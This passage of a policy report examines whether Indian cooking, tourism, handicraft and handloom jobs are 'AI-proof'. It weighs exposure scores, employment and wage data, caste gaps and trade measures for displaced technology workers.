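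Handicrafts are too varied to judge as a group. The official definition allows tools and machinery as long as the goods are "predominantly made by hand", so carved wood and metalware can qualify, as can much cheaper goods. In the survey, the most common handicraft products were bead garlands and bracelets in Uttar Pradesh, paper goods in West Bengal and leaf plates in Tamil Nadu. Few people pay extra for a handmade leaf plate, so workers who make goods like these are protected mainly by their low pay.

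## Applying the tests to cooking and tourism

A hotel cleaner and a travel agent both work in tourism, but generative AI can do hardly any of the cleaner's job and a large part of the agent's. Goyal named culinary arts and tourism as whole fields, and each includes jobs that differ this much. Over the next five years, hotel cleaners and cooks in independent restaurants have a good chance of passing the tests, while travel agents and most hotel receptionists will probably fail them. The outlook for waiters and guides depends on how much customers will pay for service from a person.

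### How many people work in these fields

The National Restaurant Association of India (NRAI) estimated in 2024 that food service employed 85 lakh people and would employ 1.03 crore by 2028. New India Abroad reports another industry estimate, of more than 80 lakh restaurant workers. Outlook Business' *Food Delivery Platforms Support 1.37 Million Workers* reports that food delivery directly employed 13.7 lakh people, up from 10.8 lakh in 2021–22.

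NRAI expects food-service sales to grow by 36% in the four years to 2028, but its figures imply much slower growth for small eateries. Sales would grow by 64% in the organised part of the trade, which includes the chains, but by only about 15% at the stalls, roadside eateries and other small places that make up the rest, which may not keep up with inflation.

A figure for hotels is harder to find because the PLFS's headline tables combine them with shops and restaurants. The underlying data record each worker's industry in more detail, so the ministry could calculate one.

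Official statistics spread tourism across several industries. A taxi driver in Agra may carry tourists in the morning and residents in the afternoon, and a farmer may sell milk to a hotel. The government therefore uses a Tourism Satellite Account, a United Nations accounting method that estimates how much of each industry's output visitors buy. Direct jobs serve visitors, as the driver does in the morning, while indirect jobs supply the businesses that serve visitors, as the farmer does.

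By this method, tourism supported 8.46 crore jobs in 2023–24, or 13.34% of all employment. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Tourism and the Architecture of Growth* (2026), direct jobs made up only 5.82% of all employment, which works out to about 3.7 crore jobs. The World Travel & Tourism Council, an industry body, gives a different total in *India's Tourism Success Story Is Just Beginning* (2026).

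| Count | Coverage | Jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government, 2023–24 | Tourism, direct and indirect | 8.46 crore |
| Government, 2023–24 | Tourism, direct only | About 3.7 crore |
| WTTC, 2025 | Jobs that travel and tourism "supported" | 4.62 crore |
| NRAI, 2024 | Food service, for tourists and residents alike | 85 lakh |

A speech about "AI-proof" tourism could therefore cite either 3.7 crore or 8.46 crore, though the larger figure includes many people who never meet a tourist. WTTC says its total is more than one in ten of the country's jobs, but it is only about 7% of the workforce implied by the government's figures.

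The official estimate of tourism's share of employment also barely changes when tourism collapses or recovers. The Ministry of Tourism (2025) put tourism's share of the economy at 1.75% in 2021–22, when the pandemic was still limiting travel, and at 5.09% a year later. Over the same period, its estimate of tourism's share of employment went from 12.66% to 12.57%. Since the employment estimate did not reflect a recovery of that size, it probably would not reflect jobs lost to AI either.

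### Visitors and what they spend

India received 91.5 lakh foreign tourists in 2025, 8.1% fewer than in 2024, according to the Ministry of Tourism's *Annual Tourism Snapshot 2025* (2026). Receipts fell by 9.5% to $31.69 billion, or by 5.5% in rupees. Arrivals from Bangladesh fell from 17.5 lakh to 4.7 lakh, which more than accounts for the overall drop in arrivals. Arrivals from all other countries rose by 5.8%.

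Officials also publish larger counts. The Ministry of Tourism's *India Tourism Snapshot* gives 2.02 crore international arrivals for 2025, including 1.11 crore Indians who live abroad. It also gives 2.53 crore "foreign tourist visits", a count in which a person who tours three states can appear three times.

Domestic travel matters much more for jobs. Indians made 428.55 crore domestic visits in 2025, according to IANS's *Domestic tourist visits reach 428.55 crore* (2026), almost 50% more than the 290 crore for 2024 in Press Information Bureau's *India as a Tourism Hub* (2026). The Maha Kumbh, a Hindu festival that drew enormous crowds to Prayagraj in early 2025, probably explains part of the jump. Domestic visitors' spending grew far less, by a little over 10% according to WTTC.

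Domestic visitors account for 86% of tourism spending. If foreign visitors spent 10% less, total spending would fall by 1.4%, and a 1.6% rise in domestic spending would make up for it. The extra domestic spending would not help a Japanese-speaking guide in Agra who has no Japanese customers.

### What a sector average hides

Occupations in these two fields have very different scores on the ILO's index. The table uses scores from Singulariki's *The GenAI exposure gradient* for an imaginary resort with 100 staff. The staff numbers are made up.

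| Occupation | ILO score | Staff | Score × staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel agents | 0.56 | 3 | 1.68 |
| Hotel receptionists | 0.51 | 12 | 6.12 |
| Guides | 0.32 | 5 | 1.60 |
| Waiters | 0.28 | 25 | 7.00 |
| Chefs | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Cooks | 0.18 | 20 | 3.60 |
| Hotel cleaners | 0.12 | 30 | 3.60 |
| Whole resort | 0.25 | 100 | 24.85 |

Fifteen of the resort's 100 staff have jobs that score above 0.5, even though the resort's average is the same as a chef's score, which looks safe. Suppose the resort closes its travel desk and replaces half its receptionists with a phone app. Nine people lose their jobs, but the average for the remaining 91 falls to 0.22, so anyone who tracked only the average would conclude that the resort had become safer from AI.

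Wang and colleagues found that accommodation and food services were among the sectors least exposed to AI in American job advertisements, but this finding is a sector average and has the same weakness.

An occupation's score can also hide how exposed its most important task is. Guides have a fairly low score, and none of their tasks falls in an exposed band. But Singulariki's *Travel Guides* lists describing the sights and answering questions as their most exposed task, and that is what most visitors hire them for. By contrast, all of travel agents' tasks fall in exposed bands, and the most exposed is making reservations, according to Singulariki's *Travel Consultants and Clerks*.

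The scores are also a poor guide to change over time. The travel agents' score fell by 0.19 between the 2023 and 2025 versions of the index. AI did not get worse at booking hotels in that time, so the fall probably reflects a change in the ILO's method.

### AI in planning, booking and guiding

Travel agents were losing work to software long before generative AI. The number of travel agents in the United States roughly halved between 2000 and 2014 as customers learned to book flights and hotels online. The work left to agents was mainly advice, such as how to visit four cities in ten days with an elderly parent. Chatbots can now give much of that advice.

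In 2025 MakeMyTrip, a large Indian booking site, launched an AI assistant that plans trips in conversation. The Indian government is encouraging such tools. IANS reports that a government factsheet credited AI with "more personalised and seamless travel experiences". A month later, Goyal called tourism a field in which India could lead because of its human skills. Both positions can hold if AI handles the planning and people do the rest, but then travel agents do not belong on the "AI-proof" list.

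Some customers still want to book in person. udChalo, which sells travel to members of the armed forces, veterans and their families, serves 28 lakh people through its digital platforms and more than 70 booking offices, according to the Press Information Bureau. Travel agents will probably also keep some work on group pilgrimages, difficult visas and trips that go wrong. The technology firms will not employ many of those who lose their jobs. India's 1,497 registered travel and tourism startups had 13,919 staff in April 2023, or about nine each.

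Translation software threatens part of a guide's income, because guides who speak a foreign language can charge more. The best measurement comes from translators, a related occupation. In 2025, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets in the United States and found that for each one-point rise in the use of Google Translate, translators' employment growth was about 0.7 percentage points lower. The effect on guides should be smaller, because they do much more than translate.

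Audio guides have existed for decades without eliminating human guides, but this is weak evidence that human guides are safe from AI. Audio guides, such as the phone app the tourism ministry released in 2019 for a dozen Indian sites, play recorded commentary and cannot answer questions. A chatbot with access to the phone's camera can answer a child's question about the elephants carved on a temple wall.

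A guide can still do things a phone cannot, such as get a family through a crowd, arrange a meal in a village or notice that someone is about to faint. Visitors on private tours of several days pay for such help, but those who want 40 minutes of facts at a monument may not. India licenses guides at protected monuments, which keeps out unlicensed guides but does not stop visitors from using their phones instead.

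### Automated check-in and ordering

The best-known attempt to run a hotel with robots went badly. The Henn na Hotel in Japan opened in 2015 with robots at the reception desk and in the rooms. Some robots created more work for the staff, and a voice assistant in the rooms woke guests because it mistook their snoring for a question. By early 2019 the hotel had removed more than half of its 243 robots.

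That is old evidence, and a hotel doesn't need a robot to automate check-in. A phone app can confirm the booking, take the payment and unlock the room, and an AI agent can answer calls about breakfast and late arrivals. The number of jobs at risk depends on the size of the hotel. Staffing one desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, or three and a half people working 48 hours each. A hotel with 12 receptionists can therefore cut several, but one with four can cut almost nobody unless it leaves the desk empty at night, which some budget hotels may do.

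Waiters' work also divides into parts that software can and cannot do. Tom Tan and Serguei Netessine studied an American restaurant chain that put tablets on its tables so that diners could order and pay without a waiter. They reported in 2020 that the average bill rose by about 1% and meals became almost 10% shorter. Restaurants with a queue at the door could use the time saved to serve more people with the same staff. Those with empty tables would gain little except the chance to employ fewer waiters.

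In India, delivery may affect waiters more than tablets do. Customers place close to a third of restaurant orders through delivery platforms, according to New India Abroad, and those meals need no waiter. Some of the work has moved to riders, who need different skills and may work for a different company.

### Cooking robots and central kitchens

Cooks have a low exposure score because chatbots can't do physical work such as stirring a pan. But other machines can, and some are already on sale in India. The Bengaluru company Mukunda Foods makes automatic dosa and stir-fry machines, which suit a chain that sells the same few dishes all day. They are less suited to an independent restaurant, where a cook may make 60 dishes in an evening, taste each gravy and adjust for tomatoes that are sourer than last week's.

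One of the few measured results comes from the American salad chain Sweetgreen, which told investors that automated assembly lines had cut labour costs by about seven percentage points of sales, roughly a quarter of its usual wage bill. But salads are unusually easy to automate, and the company has reason to present its machines favourably. Zume, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars to make pizzas with robots, closed in 2023.

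The American evidence does not show large job losses for restaurant workers as a whole. In *State of the Restaurant Industry 2026* (2026), the National Restaurant Association expected restaurants to add about 100,000 jobs during the year (0.6%) while investing in more technology, and inflation-adjusted sales to grow by 1.3%. These are a trade body's forecasts, and even if they are right, some kitchens could lose cooks while others open.

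Central kitchens are a bigger threat to Indian cooks than robots are, and they need no AI. Akshaya Patra, a charity that cooks school lunches, has kitchens that can each feed up to 100,000 children a day, with machines that make tens of thousands of rotis an hour. Restaurant chains can likewise make sauces and doughs in one place and send them to every branch.

Suppose a chain has 20 restaurants with five kitchen workers each. It opens a central kitchen with 25 workers, after which each restaurant needs only two people to heat and plate the food. The chain now employs 65 kitchen workers instead of 100 and would have to sell 54% more meals to need 100 again. Many of the remaining jobs would also require less skill. If a list protected "cooks" by name, officials might count workers who only heat and plate food as evidence that a traditional skill had survived.

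Kitchen helpers score even lower than cooks, at 0.13, but machines have done parts of their job, such as washing dishes and cutting vegetables, for decades. Many Indian kitchens still use people mainly because wages are low.

Hotel cleaning is harder to mechanise. A cleaner has to strip a bed, pick wet towels off the floor, wipe around a guest's medicines and decide whether a half-empty bottle is rubbish. Robot vacuum cleaners can handle corridors, and the towel-folding robot described earlier could replace some laundry workers, but neither can clean a whole room.

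### When customers want a person

At a luxury hotel, attention from staff is part of what guests pay for. A lorry driver who stops for dinner wants hot food quickly. A business traveller who lands at 2 am may prefer to unlock the room with a phone rather than be greeted by staff, though the same person might want that attention on another day.

The ministry could test the demand for human service with a few hotel groups. For a month, guests at randomly chosen hotels could get ₹200 off if they checked in by phone. Guests at the other hotels could also check in by phone, but without the discount. If most guests used the phone even without the discount, front-desk jobs would have little protection. If most guests offered the discount still went to the desk, that would show they valued its service at ₹200 or more.

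The law reserves little of this work for people. India's food safety regulator requires larger food businesses to have one trained supervisor for every 25 people who handle food, so the rule protects only one job in a kitchen of 25.

Price matters too, and here restaurants differ from weaving. Tatiana Andreyeva, Michael Long and Kelly Brownell reviewed American studies in 2010 and put the price elasticity of food eaten away from home at about 0.8, which means that a 10% price cut raises sales by about 8%. Indian diners may respond more strongly because they have less money. Suppose new equipment lets every restaurant worker serve 25% more customers, and wages make up a quarter of the cost of a meal. The cost falls by only 5%, even if the equipment is free. If restaurants pass on the whole saving, sales rise by about 4% at the American elasticity, and restaurants need 17% fewer workers (1.04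 ÷ 1.25 = 0.83).

Demand would then have to grow by another 20% for other reasons to restore those jobs. It might well do so in India, since people eat out more as their incomes rise. But the jobs would then depend on income growth, and a recession could put them at risk.

### How jobs vanish without automation

Tourism workers can lose their income for reasons other than automation. After Bangladesh's government fell in August 2024, India sharply restricted visas for Bangladeshis. The loss of nearly 13 lakh visitors in 2025 hurt guesthouses, restaurants and money changers in the parts of Kolkata that depended on them.

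Safety can have the same effect. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Kashmir. Domestic visits to Jammu and Kashmir fell 23%, from 2.30 crore in 2024 to 1.77 crore in 2025, and foreign visits fell 44%, from 65,452 to 36,410, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Tourist Arrivals Decline in 2025, Rajya Sabha Told*.

Problems with air links disrupted tourism in 2026. Foreign arrivals in February were 9.72 lakh, about 2% above the revised figure for a year earlier (Ministry of Tourism, 2026). In April they were 14.3% lower than a year earlier, with arrivals down about a quarter from the United States and almost a third from Britain, according to the Ministry of Tourism's *Monthly Tourism Snapshot April 2026* (2026). Indian departures to the United Arab Emirates fell by 43% in the same month. This pattern suggests the crisis in West Asia was the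 cause, because many travellers between India and the West change planes in the Gulf. By August, arrivals were 10.6% higher than a year earlier.

The crisis also reduced Indians' travel abroad. Business Standard's *Fewer Indians travelling overseas in 2026 amid W Asia crisis, rising costs* (2026) put the fall in the outbound market at 8%. Agents who sell foreign holidays lose business, but hotels in Goa or Kerala may gain some of it.

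The tests count only job losses caused by machines, so a hotel cleaner in Srinagar could be out of work even though her occupation is rated "AI-proof". A new air route or a safer road may help workers like her more than any protection from AI. NITI Aayog's *Unlocking Growth in Tourism and Hospitality Sector* (2026) also emphasises problems other than AI. It calls complex regulation and strict visa rules the biggest obstacles to growth, according to Asian Hospitality's *India weighs easing visa rules*. A hotel project needs close to 50 approvals over its lifetime.

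### Can these fields absorb other workers?

Some Indian commentators, including the chairperson of the staffing company Quess Corp, expect tourism and personal service to employ many of the people AI displaces. In The Times of India's *Can India turn AI threat into its next IT boom?* (2025), the chairperson argues that hotels and tour companies will need more frontline staff, travel consultants, chefs, guides and wildlife experts as tourism grows. The chairperson also expects frontline sales jobs in banks and shops to last because Indians prefer trust and personal contact.

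Some evidence supports the argument. WTTC expects Indian tourism to support 19 lakh more jobs in 2026 than in 2025, and much of the work is open to people without a degree. India's large domestic market also makes its tourism less dependent on foreign visitors than tourism in countries such as Thailand.

But the article lists travel consultants among the jobs that will grow, although they are among the most exposed to AI in the economy. It also lists food preparation among the tasks robots may take over, a few paragraphs before it predicts demand for chefs. A company that supplies frontline staff also has a commercial interest in the forecast.

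The number of jobs is a larger difficulty. The 18 lakh jobs that NRAI expects food service to add between 2024 and 2028 equal 5–7.5% of the 2.4–3.6 crore jobs that Goldman Sachs considers at serious risk from AI. Young people who would have joined the trade anyway will take many of the new jobs. The tourism forecasts are larger, but they can include indirect work that creates no vacancy for a former call-centre agent, such as a farmer selling a little more milk to a hotel.

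### Verdicts by occupation

These verdicts use the same definition as those for handloom.

| Occupation | What decides it | "AI-proof"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel agents | Customers can plan and book most trips themselves | No |
| Hotel receptionists | Apps replace check-in; small hotels still need someone at the desk | Only in small hotels that keep a staffed desk |
| Guides | Phones can explain and translate; people look after visitors | Only for private or specialist tours |
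| Waiters | Tablets take orders, and delivery needs no waiter | Only where customers pay for table service |
| Chefs | AI helps with menus and costs; someone must taste and lead | Probably, though chains need fewer |
| Cooks | Central kitchens and machines suit short, fixed menus | Probably in independent restaurants; not in chains |
| Kitchen helpers | Washing and cutting machines already exist | Not in large kitchens |
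| Hotel cleaners | Rooms are cluttered and differ every day | Probably |

Neither culinary arts nor tourism should go on the list as a whole. The government plans to train 10,000 guides at 20 famous sites in a 12-week course, according to the Press Information Bureau. Given these verdicts, the course should spend little time on dates and dynasties, which visitors can look up on a phone, and more on leading private tours.

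Hotel cleaning has the strongest case of the eight, although it has little to do with the traditional skills and creativity that Goyal mentioned.

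## Checking pay, numbers and who could move into the work

Before the ministry steers people towards "AI-proof" work, it should estimate how many may have to move, how many the work can take and what it would pay them. A software tester who loses her job is unlikely to welcome a hotel cleaner's wage, even if cleaning may stay safe from AI for years. Food service and tourism may have room for a good share of the technology workers at risk, but at roughly a third of a professional's pay. Handloom has long been in decline, and that would have to reverse before it could take on more workers.

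### Who may need new work

According to NITI Aayog's 2025 jobs roadmap, India could lose 15 lakh technology jobs by 2031 or create up to 40 lakh, depending on whether government, industry and universities act together to train people in AI. The roadmap also gives separate figures for technology services and customer service.

| Workers | 2023 | 2031 without action | 2031 with action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
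| Technology services | 75–80 lakh | 60 lakh | 1 crore |
| Customer service | 20–25 lakh | 18 lakh | 31 lakh |

Together, these figures imply a loss of 17–27 lakh jobs or a gain of 26–36 lakh. The 15 lakh in the headline is the low end of the loss in technology services alone, and the gain of 40 lakh is higher than the detailed figures imply.

The roadmap also reports that generative AI made software development 10–20% more productive in over 35 client projects. If that applied to all technology services and clients bought no more than before, employers would need 9–17% fewer people, a loss of about 7–13 lakh jobs. The pessimistic scenario would therefore happen only if the tools also improved or demand also weakened. NITI Aayog's partners were BCG, a consultancy, and NASSCOM, the software industry's association. Both know the work well, but NASSCOM's members would benefit from the national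 training mission on which the optimistic scenario depends.

ICRIER, a Delhi think tank, asked employers what they were already doing. *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 651 people at 620 IT firms in ten cities, collected between November 2025 and January 2026. (Deepak Mishra, the lead researcher, is not the Mishra who matched exposure scores to the PLFS.) The researchers approached about 6,500 people, of whom one in ten took part, and they call the sample "not fully representative".

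OpenAI, which sells some of these tools, was closely involved in the study. The idea came from discussions with its staff, and many charts credit an "ICRIER-OpenAI survey". The researchers thank the company for its support but do not say whether it paid for the work.

Among respondents, 65% said AI had reduced their firm's hiring and 24% said AI had increased it. The effect differed by seniority. Compared with two years earlier, 55% reported fewer entry-level staff, 42% reported more mid-level staff, and 82% reported no change at senior level.

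Mishra and colleagues conclude there is no evidence of large-scale job losses. But the survey asked mainly about the direction of change, so a firm that stops hiring 5,000 graduates a year counts the same as a startup that hires two fewer. Large firms were also the least likely to be adding entry-level staff. Only 20% reported an increase, compared with 37% of the smallest firms.

The claim that total employment kept growing comes instead from the PLFS, which shows 38 lakh people in computer programming and consultancy in 2021–22 and 52 lakh in 2023–24. Those figures end more than a year before the interviews began.

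Respondents also reported that output had risen while the team had shrunk in 38% of their firms' divisions that AI affected most. Only 11% of these divisions had a larger team and lower output.

Surprisingly, the survey found that demand had risen most for the occupations that respondents rated as most exposed to AI, such as software analysts and statisticians. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that AI assists skilled technical staff, but acknowledge that firms may instead be applying AI where demand was already growing.

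Clerks and beginners are the most likely to need new work. Of about 595 usable survey answers on which roles were disappearing from the industry, 227 named data entry and other clerical work, and 95 named entry-level programming. Some beginners are graduates whom no firm hired, so a count of layoffs would miss them.

Looking two years ahead, 44% of respondents expected no major change in their workforce, 28% expected growth and 27% expected a decline. They answered around the time AI agents came into wide use at work, so many had probably based their views on earlier tools.

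The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), published on 3 December, gives more recent expectations. It draws on a survey of more than 1,500 large employers in 55 economies about the years 2027 to 2032. Employers in India expect disruption to 28% of roles, compared with 23% worldwide, according to The New Indian Express's *Data entry clerks, administrative assistants to see max job losses* (2026).

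Employers expect the number of data-entry clerks in India to fall by 35% and administrative assistants by 25%, while AI and machine learning specialists grow by 60%, according to Prokerala's *AI to create 217 million jobs, displace 128 million workers by 2032* (2026). The headline overstates AI's effect. The 217 million new jobs are the worldwide total from five broad trends, including population growth and the energy transition. Employers expect AI itself to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million.

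The expected fall in data entry would reverse recent growth. Ahmed and colleagues found that keyboard operators, a group that includes typists and data-entry clerks, gained 7.4 lakh wage jobs in India between 2018 and 2025.

Clerks will also find few easy moves. Worldwide, 44% of the roles most similar to a declining one are also declining, and about six in ten routes into a growing role lead to a different family of jobs. The World Economic Forum expects food and drink service, farming, construction and nursing to be among the largest sources of new jobs worldwide. That supports part of Goyal's list, although large employers can say little about small restaurants and nothing about household weavers.

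### Where jobs and pay have grown

Between 2018 and 2025, India added wage jobs mainly in the occupations least and most exposed to AI. Ahmed and colleagues ranked non-farm occupations by their exposure and measured the share of Indians aged 15–59 who worked for wages in each fifth of the ranking. The share rose by 1.2–1.6 percentage points in the least exposed fifth, depending on the exposure index used, and by 0.6 points in the most exposed fifth. It hardly changed in moderately exposed occupations.

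This does not show that low exposure caused the growth, because more than half of the period came before ChatGPT's release. Most of the growth at the low end also came from outside Goyal's four fields. Mining and construction labourers gained 1.48 crore wage jobs. Cleaners, helpers and food-preparation assistants gained 47 lakh, while cooks, serving staff and housekeeping supervisors gained fewer than 20 lakh.

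Pay grew fastest for professionals, whose median daily wage rose 22.6% after inflation, from ₹758 to ₹929. For service and sales workers, who include cooks and waiters, it rose 8.2% in seven years, from ₹303 to ₹328. Pay fell by about 20% for technicians and associate professionals, who are also skilled workers.

Much of the other growth was in self-employment. India added almost 10.4 crore jobs of all kinds, and about six in ten of them were in self-employment, mostly on farms. Outside farming, three-quarters of self-employed people ran a business without hired staff. They earned an average of ₹427 a day, which includes both profit and pay for their own labour. Those who employed others earned ₹961, but they made up only 7.3% of the self-employed.

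A ministry that wants to follow these workers over time also has to check for changes in how jobs are coded. The number of self-employed managers fell by 1.8 crore, while self-employed service and sales workers rose by about as much. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that interviewers began to record small shopkeepers under a different code after 2021. An official who didn't check for this could mistake a change in codes for a boom in "AI-proof" service work.

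### When low exposure is a sign of exclusion

A person can be safe from AI because nobody would hire them for the jobs it affects. Kaibalyapati Mishra studied this among 82,830 employed graduates in the 2025 PLFS. The survey records whether a household belongs to a Scheduled Caste (communities long treated as untouchable), a Scheduled Tribe (indigenous communities) or the Other Backward Classes (other groups the government considers disadvantaged). Most of the remaining households are upper-caste.

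Mishra compared graduates within the same district and allowed for differences in age and sex. Scheduled Caste graduates worked in occupations that scored 0.24–0.27 standard deviations lower on exposure than those of upper-caste graduates, and for Scheduled Tribe graduates the gap was 0.31–0.37. A standard deviation measures how widely the scores of different occupations are spread. The gaps were similar on all three indices.

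| Graduates | Share in farm or elementary work |
| --- | --- |
| Scheduled Tribes | 32.0% |
| Scheduled Castes | 24.6% |
| Other Backward Classes | 19.9% |
| Others, mostly upper-caste | 12.1% |

Part of the gap is also within office work. Software developers make up 5.3% of upper-caste graduates, compared with 2.1% of Scheduled Caste graduates. The gap is smaller in the public sector, where the government reserves a share of jobs for disadvantaged groups. Elsewhere it is about twice as large for Scheduled Castes and three times as large for Scheduled Tribes. This suggests hiring explains some of the gap, though Mishra's method cannot separate discrimination from differences in schooling or family contacts.

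A ranking based only on exposure to AI would place a graduate's job carrying bricks among the best in the country. Mishra writes of such a labourer that "he has been displaced by something older" than a language model. A list based on traditional skills could have the same problem. Many Indian crafts have been passed down within particular castes, so a scheme that steers weavers' children into weaving could protect them from AI while keeping them out of better-paid work.

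Exposed jobs tend to pay more. Among salaried graduates, a score one standard deviation higher on Felten's index was associated with about 22% higher monthly earnings (20 log points). Eloundou's index gave a similar result. On the ILO's index, pay rises with exposure until about one standard deviation above the average occupation and then falls, because many of the most exposed jobs are clerical.

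Moving a graduate into an exposed job would not necessarily raise her pay by 22%. Software firms may choose people with better English, degrees from better colleges or relatives in the industry, who might earn more in any occupation. The PLFS does not measure most of these advantages. The occupations being compared also paid differently long before generative AI existed, so the premium is weak evidence that AI itself raises wages. Researchers could estimate the causal effect by following applicants to an oversubscribed training course that chose its students by lottery.

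Mishra expects AI to widen the earnings gap between castes by helping the people who already hold exposed jobs. If AI replaces those people instead, the gap could narrow because upper-caste graduates would earn less, without labourers earning any more.

### Room for 15 lakh people

Suppose 15 lakh technology workers lose their jobs, as in NITI Aayog's warning, and all look for work in one of Goyal's fields. Dividing 15 lakh by the number of people already in that field shows how much its workforce would have to grow to absorb them all.

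| Field | Present workers | Growth needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handloom | 35.22 lakh | 43% |
| Handicrafts, perhaps including handloom | 64.66 lakh | 23% |
| Food service | 85 lakh | 18% |
| Tourism, direct jobs | About 3.7 crore | 4% |

Handloom lost 19% of its workers between its last two censuses, so growth of 43% is not achievable. Growth looks easier in tourism, though many of the people counted as tourism workers also serve residents. A hotel vacancy in Goa is also of little use to someone with a home and school-age children in Pune.

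If 15 lakh former technology workers moved into food service over the eight years from 2023 to 2031, about 1.9 lakh would arrive each year. The restaurant association expects food service to add roughly 4.5 lakh jobs a year until 2028, so they would need about two in five of the new jobs. Past growth was slower, with wage jobs for cooks, serving staff and housekeeping supervisors rising by fewer than 2.9 lakh a year between 2018 and 2025. At that rate, they would need at least about two-thirds of the new jobs.

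Better equipment would make it harder to add these jobs. If it let each food-service worker serve 10% more customers, the trade would have to sell 29% more to grow from 85 lakh workers to 100 lakh (100 ÷ 85 × 1.10 = 1.29).

### What the move would cost a worker

A professional on the median wage of ₹929 a day who took a service job at ₹328 would lose 65% of her pay. This is only a rough guide to an IT worker's loss, because the professionals in the PLFS include teachers and nurses as well as software developers, and the service workers include guards and shop assistants. A senior developer would probably lose more than 65%, and a data-entry clerk much less. Someone who went into business alone and earned the average of ₹427 would lose 54%, though a few high earners may raise that average.

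The pay difference is large enough to matter to a student choosing between the two kinds of work. Suppose she can get a professional job but has a 50% chance of losing it to AI at once and falling back on service work. Her expected pay is (929 + 328) ÷ 2, or about ₹629 a day, nearly twice the ₹328 she would earn by choosing the "AI-proof" job at the start. Even if she would earn nothing after losing the professional job, she would do better on average by choosing it if her chance of keeping it were above about 35% (328 ÷ 929).

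The calculation leaves out the cost of a degree and the misery of losing a job. It also assumes that she can get the professional job, and getting one is the main obstacle for many of the graduates in Mishra's study. But the calculation shows why safety from AI is a poor reason to turn down a much better-paid career.

### How newcomers can push wages down

People already in a trade may also earn less when others move into it, because employers with more applicants can fill vacancies at lower pay. How far wages fall depends on the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employers increase their workforce when wages fall by 1%.

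Suppose food service had to take in 15 lakh people with no other growth in demand, raising its workforce from 85 lakh to 1 crore. With a constant elasticity *e*, the wage would fall to (85/100)^(1/*e*) of its old level.

| Elasticity of labour demand | Fall in wages | New daily wage (₹328 before) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 28% | ₹237 |
| 1 | 15% | ₹279 |
| 2 | 8% | ₹302 |

At an elasticity of 1, the former professional's pay cut grows from 65% to 70%, and 85 lakh cooks, waiters and helpers who never worked in technology lose 15% of their pay. These elasticities are assumptions, and the example is deliberately harsh because all the newcomers arrive at once. If customers were eating out more each year, wages might still rise, but more slowly than without the newcomers. Where inspectors enforce a minimum wage, pay cannot fall below it, so some newcomers would find no job instead.

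For the self-employed, the loss comes from having fewer customers. If ten guides share 40 tours a week equally, each leads four. If two former call-centre workers with good English join them, the average falls to 3.3 tours, and each guide's income falls by 17% even if the price of a tour stays the same.

Recent wage data fit this account without proving it. Among the three low-skill groups that Ahmed and colleagues studied, elementary workers gained the most jobs and had the slowest wage growth. The researchers suggest that more people were seeking such work while employers also wanted more workers. They also found that the extra pay for finishing Class 12, the last year of school, shrank by 9 percentage points, perhaps because there are now more people with the qualification than suitable jobs.

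### What could raise craft and service pay

A defender of Goyal's plan could reply that these calculations treat low pay as fixed. Pay in a trade depends on what customers will spend, how much each worker produces and how much of the price reaches the worker, and all of these can change. A weaver who moves from plain cloth to wedding saris can earn more without weaving faster. Weavers who received electronic jacquards earned 56% more a day. Ahmed and colleagues argue that India should raise productivity within low-skill work as well as help people leave it, through formal contracts, better skills, credit for very small businesses and better infrastructure.

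Some newcomers could also help the trade instead of competing for its existing jobs. A former IT worker will probably never weave as well as someone who learned as a child, but she could run an online shop for 50 weavers who now sell to one trader. If she found customers who paid more, the weavers would earn more.

At the growth rate of the past seven years, the median service wage would take more than 90 years to reach ₹929, even if professionals' pay did not rise. If it grew 5% a year after inflation, which would be very fast, it would take 21 years.

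Handloom exports would have to grow to more than nine times their present value to raise every worker's pay by ₹100 a day. They now come to about ₹3,800 a year for each worker, and the raise would cost ₹31,200 per worker over 312 days. Even that assumes all the extra money would go to the workers and none to yarn or traders. A smaller group of skilled weavers could each gain much more from the same sales, which is a better argument for supporting particular products than for sending large numbers of people into the trade.

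To show that a trade's prospects have improved, the ministry would need to find that both hours of work and inflation-adjusted hourly pay have risen. If hours rise while hourly pay falls, people may be crowding into the trade because they can't find better work. When hourly pay rises but hours fall, the trade may suit the workers who remain but has no room for newcomers. Professionals are the clearest example of both rising, with 48 lakh more jobs and a 22.6% increase in the median wage.

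Even if both rose, the ministry would not know which measure had worked. To find out, it could introduce new tools or help with exports in some craft clusters a year before others, choosing the first ones at random. It would then compare the two groups' hourly earnings and the share of the final price that reached workers. It should also check earnings in nearby clusters outside the trial, because a weaver who gains a customer may have taken that customer from a neighbour.

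## Choosing support and revising the list

Goyal expects a mix of initiatives for "AI-proof" sectors, and his ministry would mainly contribute trade measures. It can help firms find foreign buyers, negotiate lower tariffs and support labels that certify quality. The government can also help people take jobs abroad. Each measure removes a different obstacle. A lower tariff, for example, doesn't help a weaver who has no foreign customers. Officials should therefore find out what is holding a sector back before they choose a measure.

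### Exports, tariffs and labels

Export promotion is for producers who cannot find foreign buyers. The best evidence that new buyers raise incomes comes from small rug workshops in Egypt. David Atkin, Amit Khandelwal and Adam Osman gave a randomly chosen group of workshops the chance to fill orders from rich countries. They reported in 2017 that this group's profits were 16–26% higher than the other workshops'. The weavers took longer over each rug, but quality rose. The researchers' partners had already found the buyers, so the result is evidence of what an order is worth, but not evidence that a stand at a trade fair would bring one.

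A trade agreement that lowers tariffs on Indian goods could raise earnings without helping the trades on Goyal's list. His talks in Berlin covered the potential of a free trade agreement between India and the European Union, according to Prokerala's *India, Germany reaffirm to boost trade and investment ties* (2026). After the United States cut its tariffs on Vietnamese goods, the share of Vietnam's manufacturing workers in registered firms rather than household businesses rose by about five percentage points, Brian McCaig and Nina Pavcnik reported in 2018. Indian weavers might likewise leave their looms for factory jobs, which could be good for them but would shrink the handloom trade. Power-loom owners would get the same tariff cut unless the agreement set a separate rate for handmade cloth.

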